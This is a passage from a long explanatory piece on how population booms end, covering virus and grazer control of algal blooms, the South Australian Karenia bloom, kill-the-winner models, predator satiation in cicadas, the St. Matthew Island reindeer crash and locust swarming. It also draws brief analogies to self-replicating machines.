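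However, the alga also declined in the bags with little or no virus. Its numbers began to fall in all seven bags after the researchers stopped adding nutrients on day 17, and nitrate stayed depleted from then on. In the bags with few viruses, ciliates increased up to sixfold and may have eaten some of the algae. Most likely, a shortage of nitrate ended growth in every bag, and viruses made the decline much steeper in some. Vincent and colleagues found no early difference between the most and least infected bags, and they suspect that small chance differences in the starting populations determined which blooms became heavily infected.

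They measured the share of infected cells in two of the bags, but not in the most infected one. The share reached at most 10 percent in one bag and 25 percent in the other. Infected cells soon burst and drop out of the count, so a population can collapse even when the infected share is low at any one time. If all infected cells burst within a day and the healthy cells did not divide, a steady infection of 25 percent would leave about a third of the population after four days.

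### Dividing the deaths between grazers and viruses

Mayers and colleagues measured both causes of death directly in the 2018 experiment. They diluted some samples with seawater filtered to remove grazers but not viruses. The algae in these samples met fewer grazers, so any extra growth after a day showed how heavy the grazing had been. To measure the additional deaths from infection, they diluted a second set with water that was also free of viruses.

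For *E. huxleyi*, viruses caused 93.6 percent of the measured loss of carbon and grazers 6.4 percent. On the days when viral killing was detectable, its rate was 0.3 to 0.7 per day. At the highest rate, a population that had stopped dividing would halve in a day. The smallest algae in the same water had clear losses to grazers and none to viruses. The method is noisy, however, and nearly half of the death rates for *E. huxleyi* came out negative, which is impossible, so the researchers set them to zero.

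The balance between viruses and grazers can be very different elsewhere. Mayers and colleagues cite blooms in shelf seas where grazers ate up to 79 percent of what *E. huxleyi* produced. Blooms outside fjords typically contain 2,000 to 3,000 cells per millilitre, compared with 110,000 in the bags, and a virus spreads more easily when its hosts are crowded. High densities may also suppress grazing, since predators of *E. huxleyi* grow less well above about 55,000 cells per millilitre, perhaps because the chalk interferes with digestion. Across all marine microbes, viruses cause up to 30 percent of daily deaths, according to *Physiological responses of Oxyrrhis marina*.

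*E. huxleyi* can switch to a form without chalk plates that resists the virus, so some of the cells that seemed to die may have switched instead. As the chalky cells declined in 2018, cells of similar size without plates became more common, and the amount of *E. huxleyi* DNA in the water kept rising for two more days. The bloom may therefore have left resistant survivors, which grazers could still eat.

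### Clumping, sinking and programmed cell death

A single alga often sinks only a metre or so a day, but a clump of many cells can sink a hundred metres or more a day. Cells have to collide to form clumps, and collisions per litre rise with the square of the cells' concentration, so ten times as many algae produce about a hundred times as many collisions. Sinking is therefore a weak check on sparse algae but can quickly become a strong one in a dense bloom, as it did in EIFEX.

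Infection can speed this up. Vincent and colleagues used a model to estimate that an infected *E. huxleyi* cell released about four times as much sticky carbohydrate as an uninfected one. An infected cell can either burst and feed bacteria or clump with others and sink, as *Viral infection in the ocean* describes. Bacteria return some of the nutrients to the surface water, where the next bloom can use them, while sinking removes them until the sea mixes again.

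Cells can also dismantle themselves with their own enzymes, a process called programmed cell death. In 2007, Kay Bidle and colleagues found that the virus of *E. huxleyi* switches on such enzymes in the laboratory, and that a drug that blocks them prevents successful infection. Researchers have seen similar enzymes become active in plankton deprived of light or iron. Programmed cell death is thus often the final stage of death from a virus or starvation, so counting it as a separate cause would count the same deaths twice. It may still affect when a bloom ends, because cells that respond to stress in the same way can die together within a few days, long before they would have starved.

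### The South Australian bloom

A bloom that began in March 2025 at surfing beaches near Victor Harbor, South Australia, did not end in weeks, and its effects continued into May 2026. It consisted of at least five species of *Karenia*, a swimming alga that makes toxins. It affected more than 20,000 square kilometres and killed millions of animals from over 770 species or groups, according to *Preliminary investigation into the potential drivers* (Goldsworthy, Doubell and colleagues, 2026).

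Goldsworthy and colleagues at the state's aquatic research institute attribute the bloom to several conditions that coincided. A flood on the River Murray in 2023 and a record upwelling of deep water in 2023–24 had brought in nutrients. These arrived some time before the bloom, but they seem to have kept algae unusually abundant for several years. Then came a marine heatwave with calm weather and strongly layered water, which favours algae that can swim between the light at the surface and the nutrients below. *Karenia* had lived in the area at low levels for about a decade, so the bloom came from a local population that suddenly multiplied. The researchers could not determine how much each factor contributed or whether all of them were necessary, partly because monitoring before the bloom was sparse.

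The bloom continued as the sea cooled in autumn and winter. *Karenia cristata*, the dominant species for much of the bloom, took over during this cooling, and it grew best at about 13 to 15 °C in the institute's cultures.

The toxins may have weakened grazers' usual control of the algae. *K. cristata* killed tiny drifting animals in the laboratory at only 5,000 cells per litre, according to Xinhua's *Australian study reveals extreme toxicity of rare microalgae in major bloom* (2026). In August and September 2025, concentrations off Adelaide routinely exceeded a million cells per litre, 200 times that level. Some *Karenia* species also release chemicals that suppress competing algae, and they take up nutrients from the decaying bodies of the animals they poison. A self-replicating machine that could use the wreckage it caused as raw material would benefit from the same feedback.

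People could not stop the bloom either. *Algal bloom situation update*, from the state's primary industries department (PIRSA), says that nothing can dilute or disperse it. The algae declined anyway. At the end of December 2025, 20 of 21 shoreline sites around Adelaide had little or no *Karenia*, although InDaily's *Wave of algal bloom flare-ups in Yorke Peninsula and KI* (2026) reported nearly 28,000 cells per litre at a jetty on Kangaroo Island. By late April 2026, only one of more than 110 shoreline sites exceeded 10,000 cells per litre, according to a statement from the Premier of South Australia (2026). That threshold is still twice the concentration at which *K. cristata* killed small animals in the laboratory.

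In November 2026 PIRSA still listed parts of the state as affected. The heatwave had mostly subsided, and chlorophyll was slightly above average along some coasts, including Adelaide's. Harmless algae also raise chlorophyll levels, so these readings don't show whether the *Karenia* bloom is returning.

The cause of the decline is uncertain. Goldsworthy and colleagues note that scientists only partly understand how *Karenia* blooms end, even in the Gulf of Mexico, where they have studied them intensively. Their best comparison is a bloom of a related species in Tongxin Bay, China, which grew while it had few grazers and little infection. It ended as ciliates, viruses and alga-killing bacteria increased and diatoms displaced it.

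## Enemies that multiply on whatever is most abundant

The virus that killed many of the algae in the Norwegian enclosures multiplied because its host had become so common. Frede Thingstad of the University of Bergen and his colleagues have built a general theory, called "kill the winner", on this effect. A litre of surface seawater holds about a billion bacteria of many kinds, which compete for the same few nutrients. In the theory, each kind has its own virus, which multiplies when that kind becomes common and cuts it back. This leaves nutrients for slower growers, so the best competitor doesn't crowd out the rest.

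The theory includes single-celled grazers as well as viruses. *Theoretical models for the control of bacterial growth rate* (Thingstad and Lignell, 1997) assumes that the grazers eat bacteria of every kind and so set the total number of bacteria. Viruses then determine how many kinds make up that total.

### The steady state of a host and its virus

Two equations describe one strain of bacteria, B, and its virus, V, both counted per litre:

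dB/dt = μB − βBV

dV/dt = bβBV − δV

Here μ is the per-capita growth rate of the bacteria after all losses except those to the virus. The infection rate β measures how easily a virus finds and infects a cell, so each cell's risk of infection per hour is βV. The burst size b is the number of viruses an infected cell releases when it bursts, and δ is the fraction of viruses lost per hour. For simplicity, the equations leave out the delay between infection and bursting.

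At a steady state neither number changes. Setting the second equation to zero and dividing by V gives bβB = δ, and setting the first to zero and dividing by B gives μ = βV. Therefore

B* = δ/(bβ) and V* = μ/β

*A theoretical analysis of how strain-specific viruses can control microbial species diversity* (Thingstad, Våge and colleagues, 2014) gives values for marine bacteria in a chemostat. The burst size is 40 and β is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ litres per hour. Decay removes 1.2 percent of the viruses per hour and the outflow another 10 percent, so δ is 0.112 per hour. B* is then about 19 million cells per litre. The nutrients could support 400 million, so the virus holds the strain at about 5 percent of its carrying capacity. The table shows the effect of changing one value, starting from a μ of 0.1 per hour.

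| Change | Bacteria per litre | Viruses per litre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 million | 670 million |
| Bacteria grow twice as fast | 19 million | 1,330 million |
| Burst size doubles | 9 million | 670 million |
| Viruses disappear twice as fast | 37 million | 670 million |
| Infection rate halves | 37 million | 1,330 million |

Faster host growth increases the number of viruses but not the number of hosts, because μ appears only in the formula for V*. Tripathi, Barber-Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Lytic and Temperate Infection Dynamics in the Environment*, found the same pattern when they solved a similar model with 10,000 random combinations of values. Raising the carrying capacity about ten-thousandfold, as extra food would, hardly changed the typical density of bacteria.

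The virus can catch up with its host because it multiplies faster as the host becomes more common. Each virus produces B/B* new ones before it disappears, so its reproduction number is 1 at the steady state and 10 when the bacteria are ten times as dense. At that higher density, the equations imply that the viruses double every 41 minutes and the bacteria every seven hours. Real viruses multiply more slowly because they spend hours inside a cell before it bursts, and the host can overshoot in the meantime.

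Real populations may therefore never settle at B*. *Population cycles and species diversity in dynamic Kill-the-Winner model of microbial ecosystems* (Maslov and Sneppen, 2017) models strains that each grow exponentially until a virus outbreak suddenly destroys most of the strain. The total for all strains stays near the carrying capacity, so counting only the total would miss the collapses. *Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic "Kill the Winner" Model* (2017) adds chance births and deaths to the equations, and strains then die out one after another unless new strains and viruses keep evolving. In *Frequency Locking to Environmental Forcing Suppresses Oscillatory Extinction in Phage-Bacteria Interactions* (2025), slow-growing strains are more likely to survive than fast-growing ones when viruses infect cells easily.

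### What this kind of control requires

The result holds only if an enemy already exists, recognises the host, multiplies on it and keeps up with its mutations. An invader that no local virus recognises starts without this check. *What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?* (Thingstad, Pree and colleagues, 2015) compares this case to rabbits in Australia.

Bacteria often escape viruses by mutating. In the 2014 example, the virus leaves 95 percent of the nutrients unused, so a resistant mutant can multiply on them even if resistance slows its growth by a tenth. The mutant then becomes abundant enough to support a mutant virus that can attack it, and this attack frees nutrients for another resistant strain. The cycle repeats until the nutrients run out. By then the species consists of about 20 strains held down by viruses and one that is still resistant.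 Together, these strains are as abundant as the nutrients allow.

Viruses can thus cut back each strain that becomes common without reducing the species' total population. If a replicator has many variants, an enemy that attacks only one of them may change which variants are common but leave the total number of replicators much the same.

### Tests in natural communities

Thingstad's model yields about ten viruses per bacterium and has viruses destroying 10 to 50 percent of bacterial production, as observed in the sea (Miki and Yamamura 2005, *Intraguild predation reduces bacterial species richness and loosens the viral loop*). This is fairly weak evidence for the model, because other models might match these observations too. Thingstad and colleagues wrote in 2015 that clear support or refutation had been hard to find. They suspected this was partly because researchers usually tracked whole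 species, while viruses attack particular strains.

A more direct test is to dilute the enemies and see which bacteria benefit. *Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports six such experiments at sea. In all six, the bacteria that grew fastest without enemies also suffered the most from grazers and viruses together. With grazers alone, the relationship was clear in only four. However, the growth rates and the rates of loss to enemies came from the same dilution experiments, so measurement errors might account for part of the relationship.

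Results from the Antarctic are more mixed. *An Explicit Test of Kill the Winner* (Connors, Coker and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 weekly dilution experiments over two summers near Palmer Station. After the early-summer algal blooms, viruses heavily attacked *Marinomonas*, a bacterium with an estimated minimum doubling time of 1.6 hours. But many other fast growers suffered only moderate losses, and a slow-growing one, *Pelagibacter*, was among the most heavily attacked. The paper calls this pattern "kill select winners". It estimates growth rates from genetic sequences, which indicate how fast a bacterium could grow rather than how fast it was growing at the time.

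### The abundance of SAR11

*Pelagibacter* belongs to SAR11, a group that makes up 20 to 50 percent of the ocean's planktonic cells. One explanation for its success was that it grows slowly and devotes resources to defence, so viruses do it little harm. A 2013 report of abundant SAR11 viruses cast doubt on this. Thingstad and colleagues responded with their strain model, in which a species can be very common despite its viruses if resistance slows its growth only slightly.

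In *Globally occurring pelagiphage infections create ribosome-deprived cells* (2024), Brüwer, Sidhu and colleagues measured infection directly by making the genes of three SAR11 viruses glow under a microscope. During a spring bloom off the German island of Helgoland in 2020, up to 19 percent of SAR11 cells were infected. The population fell by about 90 percent in five days, although the cells were dividing 1.9 times a day.

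These three viruses probably don't explain the whole fall. To outweigh such rapid division, the death rate had to be about 1.8 per day. If no more than 19 percent of cells were infected at any time, infected cells would have had to burst within about two and a half hours to cause that many deaths, but Brüwer and colleagues allow up to 24 hours. Some of the gap may come from infected cells that had lost their ribosomes (the structures that make proteins), which the 19 percent figure excludes. Other viruses and grazers may also have contributed.

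Infection was much rarer in the open ocean, averaging 1.3 percent of SAR11 cells in the Pacific and about 3 percent in the Atlantic and Southern Oceans. In *Long-read powered viral metagenomics in the oligotrophic Sargasso Sea*, SAR11 accounted for about half of the bacterial sequences at a depth of 80 metres, but its known viruses were scarce. Viruses may therefore control SAR11 strongly during short outbreaks and only weakly the rest of the time.

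### Piggyback the winner

Instead of killing its host straight away, a temperate virus can insert its genes into the host's chromosome, where the cell copies them each time it divides. In 2016 Ben Knowles, Forest Rohwer and colleagues proposed that viruses do this more often when bacteria are abundant and growing fast, which they called "piggyback the winner". They had found fewer viruses per microbe in denser communities, from soil to human lungs, and more genes typical of temperate viruses on coral reefs with more microbes. Silveira and Rohwer explain in *Piggyback-the-Winner in host-associated microbial communities* (2016) that an inserted virus also stops closely related viruses from infecting the same cell. If they are right, viral control weakens when the bacteria are thriving.

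Tripathi and colleagues represent this by multiplying the production of viruses by B/K, the share of the carrying capacity in use. The steady state then becomes √(Kδ/(bβ)). With the values used earlier, that is 86 million bacteria per litre instead of 19 million. The steady state also rises with the food supply, growing tenfold when K grows a hundredfold.

The falling ratio of viruses to microbes turned out to be poor evidence for the proposal. Joshua Weitz and colleagues objected in 2017 that viruses which always kill their hosts could also produce a falling ratio, and Tripathi and colleagues found one in all three models they compared. In *Caution in inferring viral strategies from abundance correlations in marine metagenomes* (2019), Alrasheed, Jin and Weitz reanalysed a study that had reported such a pattern in marine genetic data and judged most of the relationships spurious. Knowles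 and colleagues themselves later pooled 39 studies that had used chemicals to activate inserted viruses. They found no significant link between inserted viruses and host density, according to *Mitomycin C eliminates cyanobacterial transcription without detectable prophage induction*.

Recent fieldwork hasn't settled the matter. A 2026 study of the Mar Menor, a nutrient-rich lagoon in Spain, found more viruses that always kill their hosts than temperate ones (*Ecology of prokaryotic DNA viruses in a highly impacted coastal lagoon*). Connors and colleagues found little sign of inserted viruses in the Antarctic at any time in summer. In contrast, *Ecosystem health shapes viral ecology in peatland soils*, from December 2025, interprets its data as evidence of piggybacking, but it relies on the relative abundance of viruses and hosts, which is weak evidence for the reasons above.

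The case for piggybacking is stronger in animal guts, where bacteria are extremely dense. *Quantification of Lysogeny Caused by Phage Coinfections in Microbial Communities* cites data from mice in which 66 percent of the bacterial genomes contained inserted viruses. Elsewhere, adding nutrients could be a better test, because bacteria should become much denser if their viruses piggyback but hardly denser if the viruses always kill.

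### Predators that become full

A virus turns each host it kills into dozens of new viruses within hours. A bird that eats an insect is still one bird, and it can eat only so many in a day. The functional response describes how the number of prey that one predator eats changes with the density of prey. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished three types:

- In type I, the number eaten rises in proportion to prey density, in some cases up to a fixed maximum.
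- In type II, it rises more and more slowly towards a maximum, because the predator needs time to handle each catch.
- In type III, it starts low, then rises steeply and finally levels off. Predators may overlook rare prey or concentrate on whatever is most common, a habit known as prey switching.

For type II, a predator eats aN/(1 + ahN) prey per day, where N is the number of prey, a is the share it would catch in a day if handling took no time, and h is the handling time per prey. In this example, a is 0.1 and h is a twentieth of a day, so the predator can eat at most 20 prey a day. For type III, a rises with the number of prey, as 0.001N. The table gives the share of the prey that one predator eats per day, with the same maximum of 20 for type I.

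| Number of prey | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Once the predator is full, adding more prey lowers the risk to each one. Suppose the prey increase by 5 percent a day when nothing eats them. A type II predator eats more than 5 percent of them a day when there are fewer than 200, so a population that small dies out, which is a strong Allee effect. A larger population keeps growing. A type III predator holds the prey at about 59, because it eats less than 5 percent of them a day when there are fewer. But if a mild season or an influx from elsewhere raises their number above 341, they also keep growing.

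Faster growth helps prey escape predators, though it doesn't help hosts escape viruses. If the prey increased by 10 percent a day, neither predator could stop their growth at any density.

Predators could regain control if their numbers rose through breeding or arrivals from elsewhere, which ecologists call the numerical response. Stopping 10,000 prey that grow by 5 percent a day would take about 26 of these predators, and stopping a million would take 2,500. Predators that breed once a year can't increase that fast, since the prey double every two weeks. People who could dismantle only a fixed number of self-copying machines per day would also fall behind.

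### Periodical cicadas

Periodical cicadas in the eastern United States survive by emerging in greater numbers than their predators can eat. They feed on tree roots underground for 13 or 17 years, and then a whole generation comes up at about the same time. Densities can approach 400 per square metre, the highest known for any insect emergence, according to *Changes in white oak (Quercus alba) phytochemistry in response to periodical cicadas*.

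*Urbanization disrupts latitude‐size rule in 17‐year cicadas* gives a range of 30,000 to 3.5 million cicadas per hectare. If each bird ate 50 a day for a month, 20 birds per hectare could eat the whole of the sparsest emergence, but the densest would require more than 2,300. The 17-year gap also prevents predators from building up their numbers between emergences. Animals can multiply on food that returns more often. *Response of an Apex Mammalian Predator to an Emergence* describes how mice in Virginia bred for longer and became more numerous after large acorn crops.

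Predators' limited appetite may also explain why the cicadas emerge together. *The winner takes it all* models insects that breed once, after a fixed number of years, so those that emerge in different years form separate populations. Predators eat a larger share of a small emergence than of a large one, so the largest population loses the smallest share and, over many generations, can become the only one left.

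## The reindeer of St. Matthew Island

St. Matthew Island lies in the Bering Sea between Alaska and Siberia and covers 332 square kilometres. Its only native land mammals were a vole and the arctic fox, so reindeer had no predators there. In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 yearling reindeer on the island, 24 females and five males, as an emergency food supply for the crew of a radio station. The crew soon left without shooting any. About 6,000 reindeer lived on the island in the summer of 1963, but only 42 in 1966.

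The reindeer of St. Matthew Island are probably the best-known example of overshoot in wild animals. They overgrazed the island, but ecologists disagree about whether that caused the crash. Writers often retell the story as a warning that a species can starve by destroying its own food supply.

### Nineteen years of growth

Most of the evidence comes from the biologist David Klein, who visited the island in 1957, 1963 and 1966. The numbers in the table are from his 1968 paper, *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*.

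| Summer | Reindeer | Average yearly growth since the previous count | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | | |
| 1957 | 1,350 | 34% | 2.3 years |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 28% | 2.8 years |
| 1966 | 42 | | |

From 1944 to 1963 the per-capita growth rate averaged 0.28 per year, which gives a doubling time of about two and a half years. The reindeer had plenty of lichen, their preferred winter food, and few died. In 1957 the females weighed 24 to 53 percent more than those in domestic herds.

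By 1963 adult females weighed 38 percent less than in 1957 and adult males 43 percent less, which put them close to the weight of domestic reindeer. Klein also reported that fawns had fallen from 75 to 60 per 100 adult females, and yearlings from 45 to 26. He estimated from these ratios that the herd's growth had slowed from about 29 percent a year to 17 percent, and he concluded that the island was overcrowded.

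### Living on stored food

Lichens, which are partnerships between a fungus and an alga, grow very slowly. *Assessment of Alaska reindeer populations and range conditions* (Swanson and Barker, 1992) cites growth rates of 3.4 to 5.3 millimetres a year for two kinds that reindeer eat. On neighbouring Hall Island, which the reindeer never reached, the lichen mat was 8 to 12 centimetres deep, so it held at least 15 years of growth. On St. Matthew's old wintering grounds in 1963, the mat was seldom deeper than one centimetre.

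Klein (1987), in *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, reports that lichen covered 74 percent of the ground in eight small plots in 1957 and 13 percent in 1963. Four of the plots were fenced, but they could have kept only about 25 percent cover even if the open plots had lost all their lichen. The reindeer had trampled and broken the lichen before Klein put up the fences, and he thinks strong winds then blew much of it away.

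The lichen has recovered very slowly. According to *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming* (Klein and Shulski, 2009), the lichen on St. Matthew weighed 6 percent as much as Hall Island's in 1985 and 12 percent as much in 2005. Partly because the climate had become warmer and drier, it took about twenty years to double, eight times as long as the reindeer had taken.

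A simple calculation shows how such a herd can lower its own carrying capacity, K. Suppose the island starts with 20,000 winter rations of lichen, each enough to feed one reindeer for a winter. If R rations remain in spring, the lichen grows back over the summer by

0.1 × R × (1 − R/20,000)

This growth rate is high compared with the lichen's recovery after 1985. Regrowth is greatest when half the lichen is left, at 500 rations a year, so the island can feed at most 500 reindeer indefinitely. The herd starts at 29 and grows by 32.4 percent a year, the real herd's average, as long as every animal gets a ration.

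| Year | Reindeer | Rations before winter | Regrowth the next summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 29 | 20,000 | 3 |
| 1955 | 640 | 18,600 | 180 |
| 1959 | 1,950 | 15,600 | 430 |
| 1961 | 3,420 | 12,000 | 490 |
| 1962 | 4,530 | 9,100 | 350 |
| 1963 | 6,000 | 4,900 | |

The herd passes the sustainable limit of 500 in 1955, when 93 percent of the lichen remains, and no animal goes hungry for another eight years. After 1961, the lichen that survives each winter is too sparse to regrow as fast as before, so K falls. With 1,000 rations left, the lichen would regrow by only 95 a year, and the island could support only 95 reindeer instead of 500. While most of the stock remained, machine replicators that used scrap metal or stored fuel could likewise multiply far beyond the number that new supplies would support.

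The starting figure of 20,000 is a guess that makes the food run short in the same winter as the real die-off, so the calculation can't confirm what killed the herd. It also leaves out the willows, sedges and grasses that reindeer eat when lichen is scarce. These plants had spread on St. Matthew as the lichen disappeared.

### Overgrazing or snow

Nobody was on the island when the reindeer died. Coast Guard hunters who landed in August 1965 saw about 40 live animals and many bleached skeletons. The skeletons that Klein examined a year later had no fat in the marrow, which is strong evidence of starvation. He also found the bones of four unborn fawns. The fawns were slightly larger than fetuses from reindeer shot on St. Paul Island in mid-February 1963, so he concluded that their mothers had died in late February and March. The condition of the skeletons pointed to deaths in 1964 rather than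 1965.

The winter of 1963–64 was exceptionally harsh. On Nunivak, an island about 400 kilometres to the east, snow depths from January to April were the greatest in a 20-year record and reached 122 centimetres. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports that Klein and two climatologists later reconstructed the weather and found almost constant windstorms in February and March, with a week of wind chills below −40 degrees. Deep snow with a hard crust would have kept the reindeer from most of the food that remained.

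Klein attributed the die-off to a combination of overgrazed lichen, too many animals, their poor condition and extreme weather. Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, argue that the weather alone was enough to cause it. They accept that the reindeer had badly depleted the lichen and would eventually have run short of food, but they expect this would have caused a decline over several years.

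Miller and colleagues base part of their case on a correction to Klein's figures. His 1957 figure of 75 fawns per 100 females apparently came from a small sample that he had earlier rejected as biased. The better estimate is 60, the same as in 1963, so the figures no longer show a drop in fawns. The evidence on yearlings is contradictory. Klein counted 26 per 100 females in the live herd of 1963, but the skeletons from the die-off give a ratio of 65 per 100. Miller and colleagues think the true figure was somewhere between the two and had probably changed little since 1957.

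They also point out that the herd grew by 28 percent a year between 1957 and 1963, which suggests it was not short of food. However, that figure is only an average, calculated from two counts. The herd would have reached the same total if it had grown by 31 percent a year for five years and then by 17 percent, Klein's estimate for 1963.

Reindeer populations can crash without being crowded. Miller and colleagues report that wild caribou, which belong to the same species, declined by 83 percent on Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic in the winter of 1996–97. Bathurst had only 0.03 caribou per square kilometre before the crash, whereas St. Matthew had 18 reindeer per square kilometre in 1963. The Bathurst crash shows that severe snow and ice can be enough to cause a collapse, but overgrazing may still have contributed to the one on St. Matthew.

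Klein's best evidence that weather alone did not cause the die-off is that two other herds survived the same winter. The reindeer on St. Paul did well, and those on Nunivak suffered considerable losses but no large die-off. Winters on St. Matthew are generally milder than on Nunivak and harsher than on St. Paul, so its weather may have been within the range that these herds survived. But St. Matthew had no weather station, and a local layer of ice could have sealed off the plants. Nunivak is also about thirteen times larger than St. Matthew, which gave its reindeer more places to look for food.

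The disagreement is partly about how much of the food the snow covered. The next table repeats the calculation above with some of the lichen out of reach under snow for a whole winter, on the assumption that reindeer that don't get a ration die.

| Lichen out of reach | Survivors from the 1957 herd of 1,110 | Survivors from the 1963 herd of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,110 (100%) | 4,900 (82%) |
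| 80% | 1,110 (100%) | 980 (16%) |
| 99% | 180 (16%) | 49 (1%) |

If the snow covered 80 percent of the lichen, the earlier herd would lose no animals and the later one would lose five of every six. If it covered 99 percent, most of the reindeer would die in either year, as Miller and colleagues argue. Nobody measured how much food the reindeer could actually reach.

Klein's three visits establish that the herd multiplied about 200-fold and stripped most of the lichen from its winter range, and that almost all the reindeer then starved. Most likely the snow determined when the crash came, and overgrazing made it worse. But we can't tell how much each contributed from a single case, because nobody can rerun that winter with a smaller herd or thicker lichen. The case is even weaker evidence that overgrazing always ends in a sudden crash.

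The herd, which had grown from 29 animals, died out because it had no male able to breed, not from hunger. In 1966 Klein's team found 42 reindeer but no fawns or yearlings. Only one of the 42 was known to be male, and he was apparently infertile. The team shot ten for study, including the male, and the females they shot were heavier than those of 1963. The last reindeer on the island probably died in 1982.

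### Why other island herds fared differently

In 1911 the US government released 25 reindeer on St. Paul and 15 on St. George, two of the Pribilof Islands. The St. Paul herd doubled about every four years and reached 2,046 in 1938. At 19 animals per square kilometre, it was slightly denser than the St. Matthew herd at its peak. Over the next twelve years it fell to eight animals.

In *Conservation of erupting ungulate populations on islands*, Gunn, Miller and Barry (2003) use the slow decline of St. Paul's reindeer to challenge the assumption that a fast-growing herd must crash. The herd decreased by less than 7 percent in the first year, 36 percent in the second and 4 percent in the third. The worst losses came at the end, when it shrank from about 250 to 8 in three years. Gunn and colleagues suspect that snow and ice caused these losses, because the herd was by then very sparse.

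However, the number of animals per square kilometre is a poor measure of crowding once the food has gone. *The Role of Lichens, Reindeer, and Climate in Ecosystem Change* (Klein and Shulski, 2011) reports that a biologist who visited St. Paul in 1942 found hardly any lichen left. Even 250 reindeer may have been too many for what remained, so the late losses don't rule out a food shortage.

People brought 31 more reindeer to St. Paul in 1951. That herd grew to about 700 by 1962 and has since fluctuated below that number, partly because managers have sometimes culled it to protect the food supply.

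The herd on St. George peaked in 1922 at 222 animals, or only 2.4 per square kilometre, then fell and stayed at 40 to 60 for about fifteen years. Klein and Shulski think hunting probably contributed to the difference, because the villagers on St. George could reach their reindeer more easily. Records of the herd are too sparse to confirm this.

A herd can also level off if it switches to food that grows back quickly. On South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, reindeer largely eliminated the lichens but could live on grasses that tolerate heavy grazing. Klein reported that their numbers had apparently stabilised at about 4,000 by the 1950s, although he noted that winters there are also milder. The cause is less clear on Hagemeister Island, off Alaska. *Ecology of Reindeer on Hagemeister Island, Alaska* (Stimmelmayr, 1994) describes a herd that grew from 144 to about 1,000 and then fluctuated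 around 800. The lichen was in poor condition, but Stimmelmayr found no conclusive evidence that food limited the herd.

The Soay sheep of St. Kilda, a group of islands off western Scotland, crash repeatedly without dying out. In 1932, two years after the last permanent residents left, people moved 107 of them to Hirta, the main island. The sheep have lived there without predators or management ever since. Their numbers have swung between about 600 and more than 2,000, and in the worst winters over half of them die.

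Biologists have separated the effects of crowding and weather much better on Hirta than on St. Matthew, because they have counted Hirta's sheep for decades and followed thousands of marked individuals. When there are few sheep, their numbers usually grow whatever the weather. When there are many, a mild winter may do little harm, but a wet and stormy one can cause a crash. Tim Coulson and colleagues found in 2001 that the outcome also depends on the sheep's age and sex, since lambs, males and old females die more readily than females in their prime.

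The sheep live mainly on grass, which grows back in the summer after a crash, so heavy grazing one winter barely lowers the carrying capacity for the next. Many females can breed in their first year, and numbers often recover within a few years. More males than females die in a crash, but enough rams have always survived to father the next year's lambs.

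## How desert locust plagues start, spread and collapse

Crowding turns desert locusts into insects that travel together in search of food, so unlike the reindeer on St. Matthew Island, they can leave when they have eaten what is around them. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), which forecasts where the locusts will breed, reports in *Desert locust outbreak persists in Northwestern Africa* (2025) that a dense swarm holds up to 80 million adults per square kilometre, and that they can eat as much in a day as 35,000 people.

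In quiet periods, called recessions, desert locusts live thinly scattered across about 25 dry countries between Mauritania and northwestern India. FAO estimates that at other times their swarms can threaten about 50 countries. An outbreak is a local increase in which locusts start to form groups. It becomes an upsurge if they breed successfully for several generations and spread through a region, and a plague if swarms then infest several regions for a year or more.

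### From solitary to swarming

Desert locusts take two forms so different that biologists once thought they were separate species. Solitary locusts are camouflaged, creep slowly, fly mostly at night and avoid each other. Gregarious locusts have bright colours, walk fast, fly by day, eat more kinds of plants and are attracted to each other. The same insect can change from one form to the other and back. Burrows, Rogers and Ott (2011) explain in *Epigenetic remodelling of brain, body and behaviour during phase change in locusts* that the change to the gregarious form starts when solitary locusts multiply until there are too many to keep apart, and patchy food forces them together.

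Researchers measure the change from solitary to gregarious behaviour by watching a locust in an arena with a group of others behind a clear partition at one end. *Rapid behavioural gregarization in the desert locust* combines the locust's walking speed, resting time, grooming and time spent near the group into a single score, based on 196 locusts reared in crowds and 196 reared alone. After two to four hours in a crowd, solitary locusts behave just like those from families that have lived in crowds for many generations. Colour takes a lifetime to change, and body shape takes several generations.

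The sight and smell of other locusts can trigger the new behaviour, but only in combination. Touch can also trigger it. In a crowd, locusts keep knocking against each other's hind legs, and researchers can produce the same effect in a lone locust by stroking its legs with a small paintbrush.

Both signals raise the amount of serotonin, a chemical messenger, in the nerve centres of the thorax. Burrows and colleagues report that the most gregarious locusts had three times as much of it as solitary ones. To test whether serotonin causes the change, the researchers altered it directly. Crowded locusts kept behaving like solitary ones when a drug blocked serotonin's action or production. Serotonin applied to the nerve centres made locusts gregarious even if they had never met another locust. Serotonin seems only to start the change, because the extra serotonin disappears within a day, and locusts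 that have long been gregarious have less than half as much as solitary ones.

Serotonin has the opposite effect in the migratory locust, *Locusta migratoria*, as the title of *Serotonin enhances solitariness in phase transition of the migratory locust* indicates.

The best evidence for a scent that gathers locusts also comes from the migratory locust. Le Kang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested six compounds that only gregarious locusts emit, and one of them, 4-vinylanisole, attracted both solitary and gregarious locusts of all ages and both sexes. Solitary locusts begin to release it when four or five are together, and its concentration rises with the size of the group, according to Science News' *A single molecule may entice normally solitary locusts to form massive swarms*. Locusts were much less attracted to the scent when the team disabled the gene for the receptor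 that detects it. In the field, sticky traps baited with it caught modestly more locusts than unbaited ones, but the researchers tested this only at short range.

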